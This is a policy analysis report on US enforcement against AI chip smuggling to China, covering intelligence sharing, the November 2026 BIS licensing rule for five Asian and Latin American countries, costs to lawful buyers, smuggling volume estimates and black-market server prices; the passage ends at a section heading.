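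The best-documented AI chip cases began with an anonymous tip (Singapore), what Commerce describes as its own monitoring (Megaspeed), and a private firm's discovery (Huawei). In none of them is shared intelligence publicly known to have led to a seizure or arrest. This is only weak evidence that sharing intelligence doesn't work, because officials would have good reason to hide an intelligence source's role in a successful case.

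### False matches and unread warnings

Most buyers are honest, so even a fairly accurate screening system would flag many innocent companies. The 2024 smuggling estimate equals about 58 orders the size of the Malaysian one. Suppose a different front company placed each order, and screening flags 90 percent of fronts and 5 percent of honest buyers.

| Honest buyers per front company | Fronts flagged | Honest buyers flagged | Share of flagged companies that are innocent |
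|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52 | 29 | 36% |
| 100 | 52 | 290 | 85% |

Names are a common source of error. Different Chinese names can look identical in the Latin alphabet, and BIS reportedly has few Mandarin speakers to tell them apart. A company could lose its supplier because its director shares a smuggler's name, and it couldn't rebut evidence it isn't allowed to see. BIS could limit the harm by treating a match as a reason to ask for documents, and by withdrawing the warning after about a month if nothing confirms it.

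Chung would use intelligence to add companies more freely to the Unverified List, BIS's public watch list of foreign companies whose legitimacy it can't confirm. He argues that better intelligence would also help concentrate restrictions on companies with demonstrable ties to the Chinese military or security services. But many smugglers may have no such ties, and a narrow search for military connections would miss them. For example, a broker who sells to an online retailer is still breaking the rules.

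BIS also needs people who can act on what it receives. If a joint team produced five good leads a week, that would add fewer than two a year to the 19 the average agent already has, and the new leads might well be better. Urgent warnings would be harder to handle, because someone would have to be on duty, even on weekends, to read classified messages and call a customs service.

### Allies and commercial secrets

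The United States already exchanges intelligence with many governments, most closely with its Five Eyes partners, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Chung says exchanges on AI remain narrow and irregular, and he would extend them to include the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, which produce chips or the machines that make them. For smuggling, Malaysia and Singapore matter at least as much, because many chips are diverted there.

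Chung argues that governments may share information about smuggling privately even when fear of political or economic retaliation keeps them from doing so publicly. His example is the Cold War committee through which Western allies coordinated limits on technology exports to the Soviet bloc. The committee is evidence that allies can agree on controls, but we can't infer from it how many shipments the shared intelligence stopped. Recent experience is less encouraging, since Singapore complained that the US gave it limited help with ordinary police cooperation, which should be easier than sharing intelligence.

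Partners may also fear that the United States will use their information for commercial gain, because the Commerce Department promotes American exports as well as restricting them. A Dutch agency might hesitate to tell the department about a Dutch toolmaker's customers when the department also helps the toolmaker's American competitors. US policy has long prohibited spying to benefit American companies, but Chung says intelligence agencies are unsure what research into foreign technology the policy allows, and that this makes them slow to assign people to export cases.

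American companies have a similar worry about what they tell BIS. If Nvidia reports a suspicious customer, it may have to reveal prices and sales plans that it doesn't want spy agencies to have. Chung proposes keeping companies' compliance reports separate from intelligence work and having inspectors general check that officials respect the separation. But a joint team would be most useful if it could compare those reports with intelligence. A workable compromise might be to let the team search for a buyer's name or a serial number without seeing the rest of a company's file.

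### What the 2026 intelligence bills would change

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes several measures that could help, although it would not create a team to pursue chip smugglers.

| Measure | What it would do | Relevance to chip smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| Counterintelligence office at Commerce | Bring intelligence staff and secure communications into the department's headquarters, with a target date of January 1, 2028 | Could speed up delivery of intelligence, but its main job would be protecting Commerce from spies |
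| Wider sharing | Clarify that the Director of National Intelligence can share intelligence with other federal agencies | Would remove a possible reason for withholding it from BIS |
| Cooperation in Asia | Improve intelligence ties with regional allies and partners | Could help with requests to hold shipments |
| Warnings to AI developers | Start a three-year NSA program to share threat information | Doesn't cover chip sellers, but could be a model for them |
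| Export risk assessments | Require one at least 90 days before Commerce grants an AI chip license | Would bring intelligence into decisions before chips leave |

On Asia, Eastern Mirror's *Ukraine intelligence support stays in focus in US Senate bill* lists eight countries the bill names, including Thailand and India but not Malaysia or Singapore. The stated aims are to deter aggression and keep the region stable, so chip smuggling might get little attention.

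The bill also urges the Director of National Intelligence to make foreign cybercriminals, such as scam centers, a national intelligence priority, but it has no equivalent section on chip smuggling. However, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a classified annex, so the committee could have directed money to the problem without saying so publicly.

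The export risk assessments could help the most, but they could also take analysts away from finding smugglers. Each would cover the recipient country's export controls, its ties to China, any suspected transfers of AI technology and whether US agencies could detect a diversion in near real time. Much of this is about the country rather than the buyer, so one assessment of Malaysia could inform many decisions. But the bill doesn't say that one assessment can cover several licenses. If Commerce granted 200 licenses a year and each needed its own assessment, analysts would have to produce about four a week.

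The Senate committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3, according to Senator Mark Warner's *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its own version on July 20, and its chairman said that version had a strong focus on the global AI race. Congress passed the 2025 intelligence act as part of that year's defense law, so negotiators could include this one in a defense bill too.

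## What would tighter enforcement cost lawful buyers and allied countries?

Checks meant to catch smugglers also take up honest buyers' time and money. The biggest test so far is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which BIS issued on November 16, 2026. The rule requires a license for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Most of the burden falls on companies there that are neither American nor under Chinese control. If a license takes 90 days, a buyer loses about $5 million of value on a $100 million order. Nvidia should lose much less if other customers are waiting for the same chips. Holding up only suspicious orders would cost honest buyers far less, but BIS has to know about an order before it can judge whether it is suspicious.

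### Who needs a license now

BIS chose the five countries because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement covers transfers within a country as well as exports, so a Malaysian distributor needs a license to sell servers to another company in Malaysia. The $120 million order and Megaspeed make it easy to see why the list includes Malaysia and Singapore, but it leaves out India, another reported smuggling route. Commerce can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

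Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the transactions are reported to BIS, which must happen monthly according to Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. If an American and a Japanese cloud company were both building data centers in Johor, the American company could take delivery at once, while the Japanese company would have to wait for a license, even though Japan is a close US ally. Nationality is a crude measure of whether a buyer will keep its chips, although the exemption has some logic because BIS can fine an American parent company much more easily than a foreign one.

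The limits on remote access apply worldwide. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule gets around that advice by controlling the chips instead of the rental. A seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of processing performance, the measure BIS uses to score chips. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers, which is a third of the Malaysian order.

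BIS decides these applications case by case. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts on online shops and social media, because it considers them less of a threat. To rely on the exemption, a data center operator has to know what its tenant is running, which the tenant may want to keep private. The tenant could also switch the same servers to training an AI model.

### How governments and companies responded

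AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that two Singaporean ministries were talking to affected companies and asking US officials how to arrange "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. The ministries also said they did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' export controls.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data center operators to comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026), but he wanted Washington to clarify the license requirements and the rules on serving third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). Malaysia planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once it officially received the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged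 re-exports*, 2026).

Two weeks later, Johari asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysian officials were struggling to enforce the rule because they lacked proper records of the customers. The US government may not have had a complete list either, because Nvidia's chips pass through server makers and distributors. License applications and the monthly reports should give BIS many of the names, and sharing them with Malaysia would take little effort.

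Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia could agree to a US condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But he would not agree to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He may have been referring to a separate part of the trade negotiations, because the condition he described concerns chips leaving Malaysia, while the five-country requirement mainly concerns chips arriving.

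Nvidia's most visible step since the rule came out has been its November 30 decision to require location checks from newer cloud companies abroad. Industry may file formal objections later, because BIS is taking comments until January 19. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the 12 million limit and on how BIS adds up computing power across several sites.

Opponents of the Remote Access Security Act have already made some of the arguments likely to come up against tighter enforcement. The bill, which the House passed in January 2026, would give the government explicit power over cloud access. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that industry groups have resisted it, as have foreign governments wary of giving Washington such broad authority over an international service.

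### Paperwork

Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expected the bill to require records for each transaction and closer vetting of cloud customers. The November rule's ownership checks are likely to create similar work for chip exporters and data centers.

BIS counts data centers as one site if they are networked to share work and data as a unified whole. An operator with 400 H100s for Chinese tenants in Johor and another 400 in Jakarta would be under the limit at each site but over it if the two were linked. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several data centers to consider keeping Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's. That could leave machines idle in one part of the network while customers wait in another.

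Companies may also need legal advice about old contracts. Morrison Foerster says BIS's rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator that relied on BIS's published advice could reasonably object if BIS later said the operator had misunderstood the law.

Paperwork costs matter most for small orders. If vetting and a license application cost $50,000 in staff time and legal fees, for example, they would add 0.05 percent to the price of a $100 million order but 12.5 percent to the price of a $400,000 server. A Malaysian university that wants a single server might find it easier to rent from an American cloud company, which doesn't need a license to receive its chips.

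### What a 90-day wait costs

Delay could cost large buyers much more. AI chips lose value even in a warehouse, because newer models keep making them less competitive. If a chip is useful for five years from the date of the order, and equally useful throughout, then:

value lost = price of the order × days of delay ÷ days of useful life

For a $100 million order, a 90-day delay costs $100 million × 90 ÷ 1,825, or about $4.9 million. The loss is larger if most of the chips' rental income comes early. The table's last column assumes that this income falls by 30 percent a year.

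| Delay | Loss if income is steady | Loss if income falls 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 38 days | $2.1 million | $4.4 million |
| 90 days | $4.9 million | $10.1 million |
| 180 days | $9.9 million | $19.4 million |

These figures leave out the cost of an empty building and any electricity the operator has already agreed to pay for. But a buyer that applies early may lose nothing if, for example, the license takes 90 days and the server maker needs three months to fill the order anyway. The worst losses therefore fall on buyers whose servers were nearly ready when the rule came out, and on those who can't predict how long BIS will take.

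Federal rules generally give the government 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but that period can be paused, for instance while officials check a buyer abroad. Reuters reported in August 2025 that applications took an average of 38 days in fiscal 2023, when BIS handled nearly 38,000 of them. It also reported that turmoil at the agency had since left thousands of applicants waiting. By December 5, the November rule had been in force for only 16 days, too short a time for a meaningful average under the new requirement.

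The main problem may be how long the new license applications take to review, rather than how many there are. Even 1,000 more a year would add less than 3 percent to the 2023 total, but tracing a Singaporean company's owners through several countries takes longer than approving a routine shipment to a known factory. BIS's 2027 budget request also seems to include little help for license reviewers, since most of the new posts are for enforcement. Some of the 38 technical experts requested could help with licensing as well as enforcement.

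Congress could make the wait for a license longer. If each license needed its own risk assessment under the Senate's intelligence bill, every buyer would wait at least three months, including buyers BIS already knew well.

### Lost sales and canceled projects

Nvidia can avoid most of the loss by selling the chips to someone else, as it expected to do when the 2023 controls took effect early. A distributor that serves only Malaysia has no such alternative, and neither does the Malaysian buyer. Nvidia would also find it harder to replace those sales if demand for AI chips weakened.

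For Malaysia, the larger risk is that companies will cancel data centers. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, reports that the government approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, which was 35 percent of all the investment it approved. Samuel Tan, who runs a Malaysian property consultancy, told Mustaffa that investors had become choosier but had not left, and that projects depending heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble raising money.

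A more pessimistic anonymous source in Shanghai said that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The source explained that operators had signed up for large amounts of electricity to secure the price, with half of that capacity reserved for Chinese clients, and were prepared to pay a penalty if they didn't use it. So some of those data centers might never have opened anyway.

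Malaysia's official figures may be similarly inflated. The 117 projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, enough to run nearly 19 million H100s if none of it went to cooling. Operators can't be planning to install anywhere near that many soon, so a cut in this total would not mean an equal cut in actual construction.

EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) cites a report that shares in one company, MN Holdings, fell by as much as 19.35 percent on November 17. The fall shows that investors were worried, but not why. They may have feared license delays, the loss of Chinese tenants or further US measures.

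Those losses don't all count against the rule in the same way. If a data center closes because it can no longer rent 5,000 chips to a Chinese AI company, the rule has worked as BIS intended, although Malaysia still loses jobs and investment from a business that used to be legal. If a hospital group in Kuala Lumpur abandons a data center because it can't get a license in time, the United States gains no security from the loss. Data centers that mainly serve social media and online shopping may lose less, partly because of the exemption for recommendation systems.

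Buyers could also turn to suppliers outside the United States. Anwar's insistence on admitting Chinese chip investment keeps that option open. As with location tracking, the risk is mainly long-term, and a few weeks is too short to observe any switch. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants American technology to spread worldwide for legitimate uses, and long waits for honest buyers would work against that goal.

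### The rule that BIS abandoned

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have imposed similar costs on far more countries. It required licenses worldwide but gave 18 close partners, including Japan and Britain, much easier access. Most other countries, including Singapore, Malaysia, Switzerland and Poland, a NATO member, would have faced limits on how much computing power they could import.

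Nvidia called the rule misguided and argued that it would weaken American leadership. The European Commission objected that EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should all be able to buy the chips freely. Morrison Foerster also describes protests from industry and US allies over the rule's impact. BIS gave similar reasons when it dropped the rule in May 2025, saying the requirements would have burdened companies, held back innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

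This is better evidence of political resistance than of economic harm, because the license requirements never took effect. The change of government also made the rule easier to abandon. Still, the resistance suggests that countries will object strongly to a system that ranks them, even before anyone has measured its costs.

The November rule avoids some of those objections by naming only five countries. It may be harsher on those five in one respect, because their companies had three days' notice instead of four months. The diffusion rule also gave trusted buyers ways to avoid applying for each shipment, including three new license exceptions and an updated program for approving data center operators in advance, according to Hogan Lovells. BIS could offer a similar standing approval to a Singaporean operator that discloses its owners and accepts random inspections. After one long review,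 the operator would receive later shipments without delay, which might be what Singapore means by trusted access.

### Do broad controls punish honest buyers?

Critics of broad licensing have a good point that it is unfair to lawful buyers. A Malaysian bank has to wait for its servers because of diversion by shell companies it can't control. In an October 2025 letter to Lutnick, Senator Tom Cotton (2025), an Arkansas Republican, credited Malaysian officials with cracking down on diversion and strengthening their own controls, but BIS still imposed the license requirement thirteen months later. Other governments may conclude that cooperation won't protect them from similar requirements.

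Supporters of strict enforcement can reply that countrywide restrictions result when earlier checks fail. If BIS had acted against Megaspeed in 2024, it might have felt less pressure to restrict all of Singapore two years later. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a Commerce Department "scrambling to show" that it was cracking down after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Officials in that position are likely to favor restricting a whole country because they can announce that sooner than they can investigate its companies.

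If BIS carried out the rule's threats against countries that tolerate evasion, honest companies there would suffer for their government's failures as well as for other companies' smuggling. But the prospect might also lead those companies to support better enforcement at home. Mustaffa reports that after BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia's trade ministry had operators warned not to host or serve any of them.

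Cotton proposed a more targeted approach for Malaysia. The United States would share information and help Malaysian officials screen the owners of new data center companies. American companies would add anti-diversion software to the chips they ship there, and customs officers would clear those chips faster, so buyers would get a benefit in return for accepting a check. The November rule offers such a benefit only to American companies.

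### Licensing everyone or holding a few

Nobody has published what it costs to find one diverted AI chip shipment by either method. BIS's counts of inspections and seizures cover every kind of controlled product. But a rough calculation shows what the comparison depends on:

cost per smuggler found = honest orders delayed × cost of each delay ÷ smugglers found

The losses below are for the earlier example of 58 front companies and 580 honest buyers, where screening flags 90 percent of the fronts and 5 percent of the honest buyers. They use the steady-income version of the delay formula. The added assumptions are that every honest order is worth $100 million and that licensing every order would also catch 90 percent of the fronts.

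| Approach | Total cost to honest buyers | Cost per front company found |
|---|---|---|
| License for every order, 90 days | $2.9 billion | $55 million |
| License for every order, 38 days | $1.2 billion | $23 million |
| Ten-day screening, then 90 days for flagged orders only | About $460 million | $8.8 million |
| No wait except 90 days for flagged orders | $143 million | $2.7 million |

If honest buyers lost $55 million per front company, they would lose about $23,000 for each smuggled chip that BIS stopped, compared with about $3,700 under the ten-day screening. The higher loss is hard to justify if a faster method would have caught the same smugglers.

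The assumption that every method catches 90 percent overstates how well each one works. A shell company with good paperwork could get a license. If full licensing caught only ten of the 58 fronts, the cost per front caught would rise to $286 million, more than twice the value of the Malaysian order. The exemption for American companies lowers the total cost because many honest orders don't have to wait, and buyers who apply early lower it further.

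The lowest-cost row in the table assumes BIS already knows about each order, which it usually didn't before November. A short notice period would give BIS that information without holding every order for three months. Sellers would send BIS the buyer's name, owners, address and electricity contract, and could ship ten days later unless BIS objected.

That would work only if BIS had enough staff to read the notices in time. Otherwise smugglers would also get their servers after ten days. BIS could start with buyers that have passed an inspection and keep the full license requirement for new companies. That requirement would have applied to both the shell company in Malaysia and Megaspeed in 2023.

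## Can enforcement keep pace with demand for smuggled chips?

Licenses and inspections are easier to justify to honest buyers if they keep chips out of China. Smugglers probably moved more chips there in 2025 than in 2024, and more powerful ones. In 2026 the black-market price of a leading Nvidia server rose to five or six times its US price. Enforcement probably caused part of that rise, but so did growing demand and the loss of other sources of computing power. Tighter enforcement could keep smuggled chips expensive and slow to arrive, but it is unlikely to end the trade while a single server can sell for more than $2 million above its cost.

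### How many chips get through?

The estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 comes from a simulation of two smuggling routes. In the first, many small sellers in China get chips through shell companies abroad. Grunewald and Fist multiply their estimates of the number of sellers (38 to 150) and the number of chips each sells in a month (17 to 1,000). In the second, up to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send a large share of them to China. The model gives a 75 percent chance that smugglers used only the first route on a large scale and a 20 percent chance that they used both. The remaining 5 percent is for the possibility that the whole framework is wrong.

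The inputs for the first route are weak. Journalists had found about 70 sellers advertising banned chips but could verify only 25. The number of chips per seller is even less certain. News reports suggested an average of about 200 a year, or 14,000 chips for 70 sellers, but at 1,000 a month the same sellers would move 840,000 a year. Grunewald and Fist allowed for such high sales because some single orders ran to thousands of chips and the biggest sellers may not advertise.

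They may have underrated the second route. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, cites reporting in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of 50,000 is 37 percent of the imports, close to the 40 percent minimum that Grunewald and Fist assumed a dishonest cloud company would divert. But Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

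Epoch AI estimated the size of the smuggling trade in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left lawful supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Second, it estimated sales inside China from the number of sellers and their volumes. It also used an estimate by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, for comparison.

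| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Both years, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 140,000 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Zakaria | Uses the figure above | 216,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 663,000 |

The last column matters because a newer chip can do the work of two or more H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds in 2025, but their combined computing power tripled. Its total is higher than Zakaria's partly because it thinks more of the 2025 chips came from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

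The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure, and Epoch AI reused their assumptions about sellers. Epoch AI's total also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which it puts at anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. For the same known cases, a 10 percent share implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80 percent share.

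None of these estimates covers 2026. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records for diverted chips. It counted only chips explicitly mentioned in those records and said its findings almost certainly understated the total. Black-market prices are the best public evidence of how the trade has changed since 2025.

### What seizures add to the price

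Suppose the authorities seize a share *s* of smuggled servers before the buyers pay. The servers that get through have to cover the cost of the ones that don't, so:

lowest price at which smugglers break even = cost of each server ÷ (1 − *s*)

To break even, smugglers who lose 20 percent of their shipments must raise the price by a quarter. Those who lose half must double it, and those who lose 80 percent must charge five times as much. If a server sells for twice its cost, smugglers can't be losing more than half their shipments for long, because they would be losing money. They are probably losing fewer, since the markup also has to cover transport, middlemen and profit.

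In 2024, by most accounts, smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones. A 5 percent markup would mean that smugglers were losing less than 5 percent of their shipments and that enforcement was adding very little to their costs. But Epoch AI's list of cases includes an order of 4,800 chips that sold for $230 million, 28 percent above the estimated manufacturer's price, and a smaller order that sold for about double.

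Rental prices also suggested that banned chips were plentiful. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cites a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese data centers charged $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States. These prices are weaker evidence of smuggling, because Chinese companies could have bought many of those A100s legally before the October 2022 ban.

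### From a small markup to $3 million

Prices had begun to rise by mid-2025, when a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips cost 3 million to 3.5 million yuan in China, about 50 percent more than in the United States, according to 3DTested's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. The newer B300 server sold for about 4 million yuan in late 2025 and for 7 million by the end of April 2026, an increase that The Next Web (2026) attributes to the arrest of a Super Micro co-founder, tighter enforcement and strong demand. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market* reports a price above 8 million yuan around June.

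The sharpest price increase came in the fall. *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that sellers were asking $3 million to $3.4 million in late November, up from $2 million two months earlier. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a November 9 price of $2.8 million, apparently for the same kind of machine.

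The table compares these B300 prices with a US price of $550,000.

| Date | Price in China | Multiple of US price | Share of shipments lost, if losses explained the whole markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $570,000 | 1.0 | 4% |
| April 2026 | $1 million | 1.8 | 45% |
| June 2026 | $1.1 million | 2.0 | 50% |
| Late September 2026 | $2 million | 3.6 | 73% |
| November 9, 2026 | $2.8 million | 5.1 | 80% |
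| Late November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | 5.5 to 6.2 | 82% to 84% |

The choice of US price affects the early rows most. Using OODA Loop's typical US price of $400,000 would put the late-2025 markup at around 40 percent instead of 4, but would make little difference to the conclusion about November.

The last column almost certainly far overstates the real loss rate. A rate of 83 percent would mean that authorities seize about five servers for every one that arrives, and there is no public evidence of seizures on that scale. Sellers can charge $3 million because buyers are competing for too few servers. Enforcement can cause that kind of shortage without seizing anything, for example if an arrest frightens a supplier out of the business.

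The price of old chips supports the same conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that A100 servers roughly tripled in price between late 2025 and June 2026, to up to 600,000 yuan ($82,000). Many of those servers were probably already in China, so their owners weren't charging for the risk of losing them at a border. The article attributes the increase to both the smuggling crackdown and a freeze by Chinese customs on chips that buyers could legally import. American enforcement had no control over the freeze.

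Demand rose at the same time. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report published in The Standard, quotes industry sources who attribute the price increase to both the crackdown and orders from Chinese technology companies. The higher price could therefore mean that smugglers are delivering fewer chips, or that they are delivering more but demand has grown faster.

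The 280,000 smuggled chips that Epoch AI estimates for 2025 would fill 35,000 eight-chip servers. At a quoted price of $3.2 million each, those servers would cost $112 billion, seven times the $16 billion of H20 orders that Chinese companies placed in their early-2025 rush. Buyers are unlikely to be spending that much on the black market, so probably either smugglers now sell far fewer servers than in 2025, or large customers pay much less than the highest prices quoted to reporters at market stalls.

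### Why smugglers could stay ahead

Grunewald and Fist write that setting up a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, while exposing one can take years. The expense would be negligible for a smuggler who used a new company for each $120 million order. The broker in the Malaysian case also supplied a website and an email address.

High prices make smuggling more worth the risk for anyone still doing it. A smuggler who buys a B300 server for $550,000 and sells it at the November price of $3.2 million earns $2.65 million before other costs. When the profit margin was 20 percent, BIS had to catch about 9 percent of orders for the maximum fine to make smuggling unprofitable. At the November price, it would have to catch about 71 percent, assuming it based the fine on the US price. Middlemen share the profit, so one smuggler may not earn all of it, but there is still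 plenty of money to pay for better disguises.

Smugglers can also choose between routes. People in the trade told the Financial Times that merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often sent servers or chips to Hong Kong and then across the border to Shenzhen. The November 2026 license requirement covers Malaysia and Indonesia but not Japan. Some buyers may not need a company abroad. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. A dishonest company in that position could get chips without a license, as Megaspeed's supplier Aivres could, though Chinese ownership is not evidence of smuggling.

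Smugglers may also be changing what they ship. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) relays a report that DeepSeek built a model using thousands of chips from servers dismantled abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it far-fetched. If the report is right, customs officers looking for 300 large servers would have missed the chips.

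More chips are also available to divert. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's disclosure that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025. The Malaysian order would have been about one in every 2,900 of those 7 million chips. If production grows and smugglers keep diverting the same share, the number reaching China grows too.

BIS has not always kept its investigators on the problem. Shalev reports that the Commerce Department assigned export-control agents to Lutnick's security detail.

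### Where the trade is vulnerable

Epoch AI lists 12 alleged diversions, and two of them, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent of the computing power. If undetected smuggling is similarly concentrated, closing a few large operations could remove most of the supply. But large cases are easier to find, so many small ones may be missing from the list. Prices rose after the Super Micro arrest, which is some evidence that one big supplier mattered, although demand was rising too.

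Nvidia's dominance helps investigators because almost all smuggled chips come from that one company. Investigators can also trace servers through invoices, serial numbers and payment records. Epoch AI notes that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, since catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. That evidence helps prosecutors and may lead them to other suppliers, but the chips already smuggled are not recovered.

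Withholding repairs is a less promising way to enforce the controls, because the owner of thousands of smuggled chips may not need help from Nvidia or a server maker when they break. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent shops in China that salvage parts from dead boards of banned chips and modify them by hand. Few chips may need replacing anyway. At the 0.45 percent yearly rate at the American supercomputing center, a cluster of 10,000 would need about 45 new chips a year, which a buyer could cover by ordering spares.

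Delay is worth more. At the faster rate of decline used earlier for lawful buyers, a chip loses about a fifth of its value during a six-month delay. Delaying all 280,000 chips in the 2025 estimate by six months would deprive their buyers of about as much computing as stopping 54,000 of them. But old chips don't always become worthless quickly. The A100's price in China rose after five years because buyers couldn't get enough of anything better.

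### Drugs and sanctions on Russia

Drug interdiction is the obvious reason for pessimism about any smuggling crackdown. Traffickers can afford to lose many shipments because drugs are cheap to produce compared with their retail price. By contrast, in late 2025, buying a B300 server legally cost nearly as much as a smuggler could sell it for, so losing one server could wipe out the profit on many others. Enforcement has since driven up prices, which makes chips more like drugs in this respect. When a server sells for $3.2 million, the original purchase is only about 17 percent of that, so a smuggler can replace a seized server from the profit on one sale and still have $2.1 million left.

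Drug smuggling is a poor comparison because drug producers can move to another valley or laboratory, while only a few advanced factories can make a B300. If Nvidia and its server makers stopped selling to doubtful buyers, smugglers would have no other source of new chips. A drug is also gone once someone uses it, whereas a chip works for years and can still carry evidence of where it came from. Epoch AI thinks tax evasion and corporate fraud are closer parallels. It based its central guess that a quarter of chip diversion is detected partly on detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud.

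Chip smugglers have an advantage over drug traffickers when selling to customers, because selling banned American chips is legal in China and the police don't intervene. But Reuters' sources said that many Chinese technology companies avoid keeping Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions. Those companies may still rent the same machines from a smaller firm.

Smuggling routes can shift quickly, as they did for Russia. Customs data cited by Grunewald and Fist show that shipments of US chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022, despite sanctions. Armenia, Georgia and Kazakhstan also began importing far more from US chip firms after the invasion of Ukraine. A Shenzhen seller told the Washington Post that Russians and Iranians had been buying from him for four or five years.

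But Russia's weapons makers can use ordinary chips, which many companies produce in huge numbers and sell for a few dollars. A Chinese company training a leading AI model needs thousands of recent, expensive ones. That should make AI chips easier to control. Their diversion may be harder to spot, though, because a sudden rise in Armenia's chip imports had no obvious local explanation, while Malaysia is building data centers that could explain its imports.

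### When renting gets harder

Chinese companies have had less reason to pay smugglers when they could rent the same chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). Most of that comes from Chinese companies' own chips and computing power rented abroad, and a smaller part comes from smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, but that figure excludes rented capacity.

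Limits on renting could therefore send some customers to the black market. The timing of the price rise fits this explanation. Downing reports that Nvidia was already restricting its partners' rentals to Chinese customers by November 9, a week before BIS announced its own limits. The B300 price had risen from about $2 million to $2.8 million by then, so the BIS rule can't have caused most of the increase unless buyers expected it.

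Outside China, the rule had the opposite effect. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, relays a CNBC report that sellers began offering thousands of B300s after the rule came out. Two people said the chips had been meant for data centers that rent to Chinese companies. Asian data centers were also looking for American tenants, and rental prices dipped. A glut in Southeast Asia and a shortage in China create favorable conditions for smuggling, especially if owners are so anxious to sell that they don't ask who is buying. Nvidia has reportedly stopped sending servers to four countries in the region, but that doesn't affect the servers already there.

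How much the rule achieves depends on how many renters switch to smuggled chips. If it ended Chinese access to 100,000 rented chips and smugglers replaced 10,000 of them, China would still have 90,000 fewer to use. If smugglers replaced them all, the United States would be worse off than before, because it can order a data center in Malaysia to cut off a tenant but can't block access to a server in Shenzhen. Current prices suggest that smugglers couldn't come close to replacing all the rented chips.

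### Measuring success

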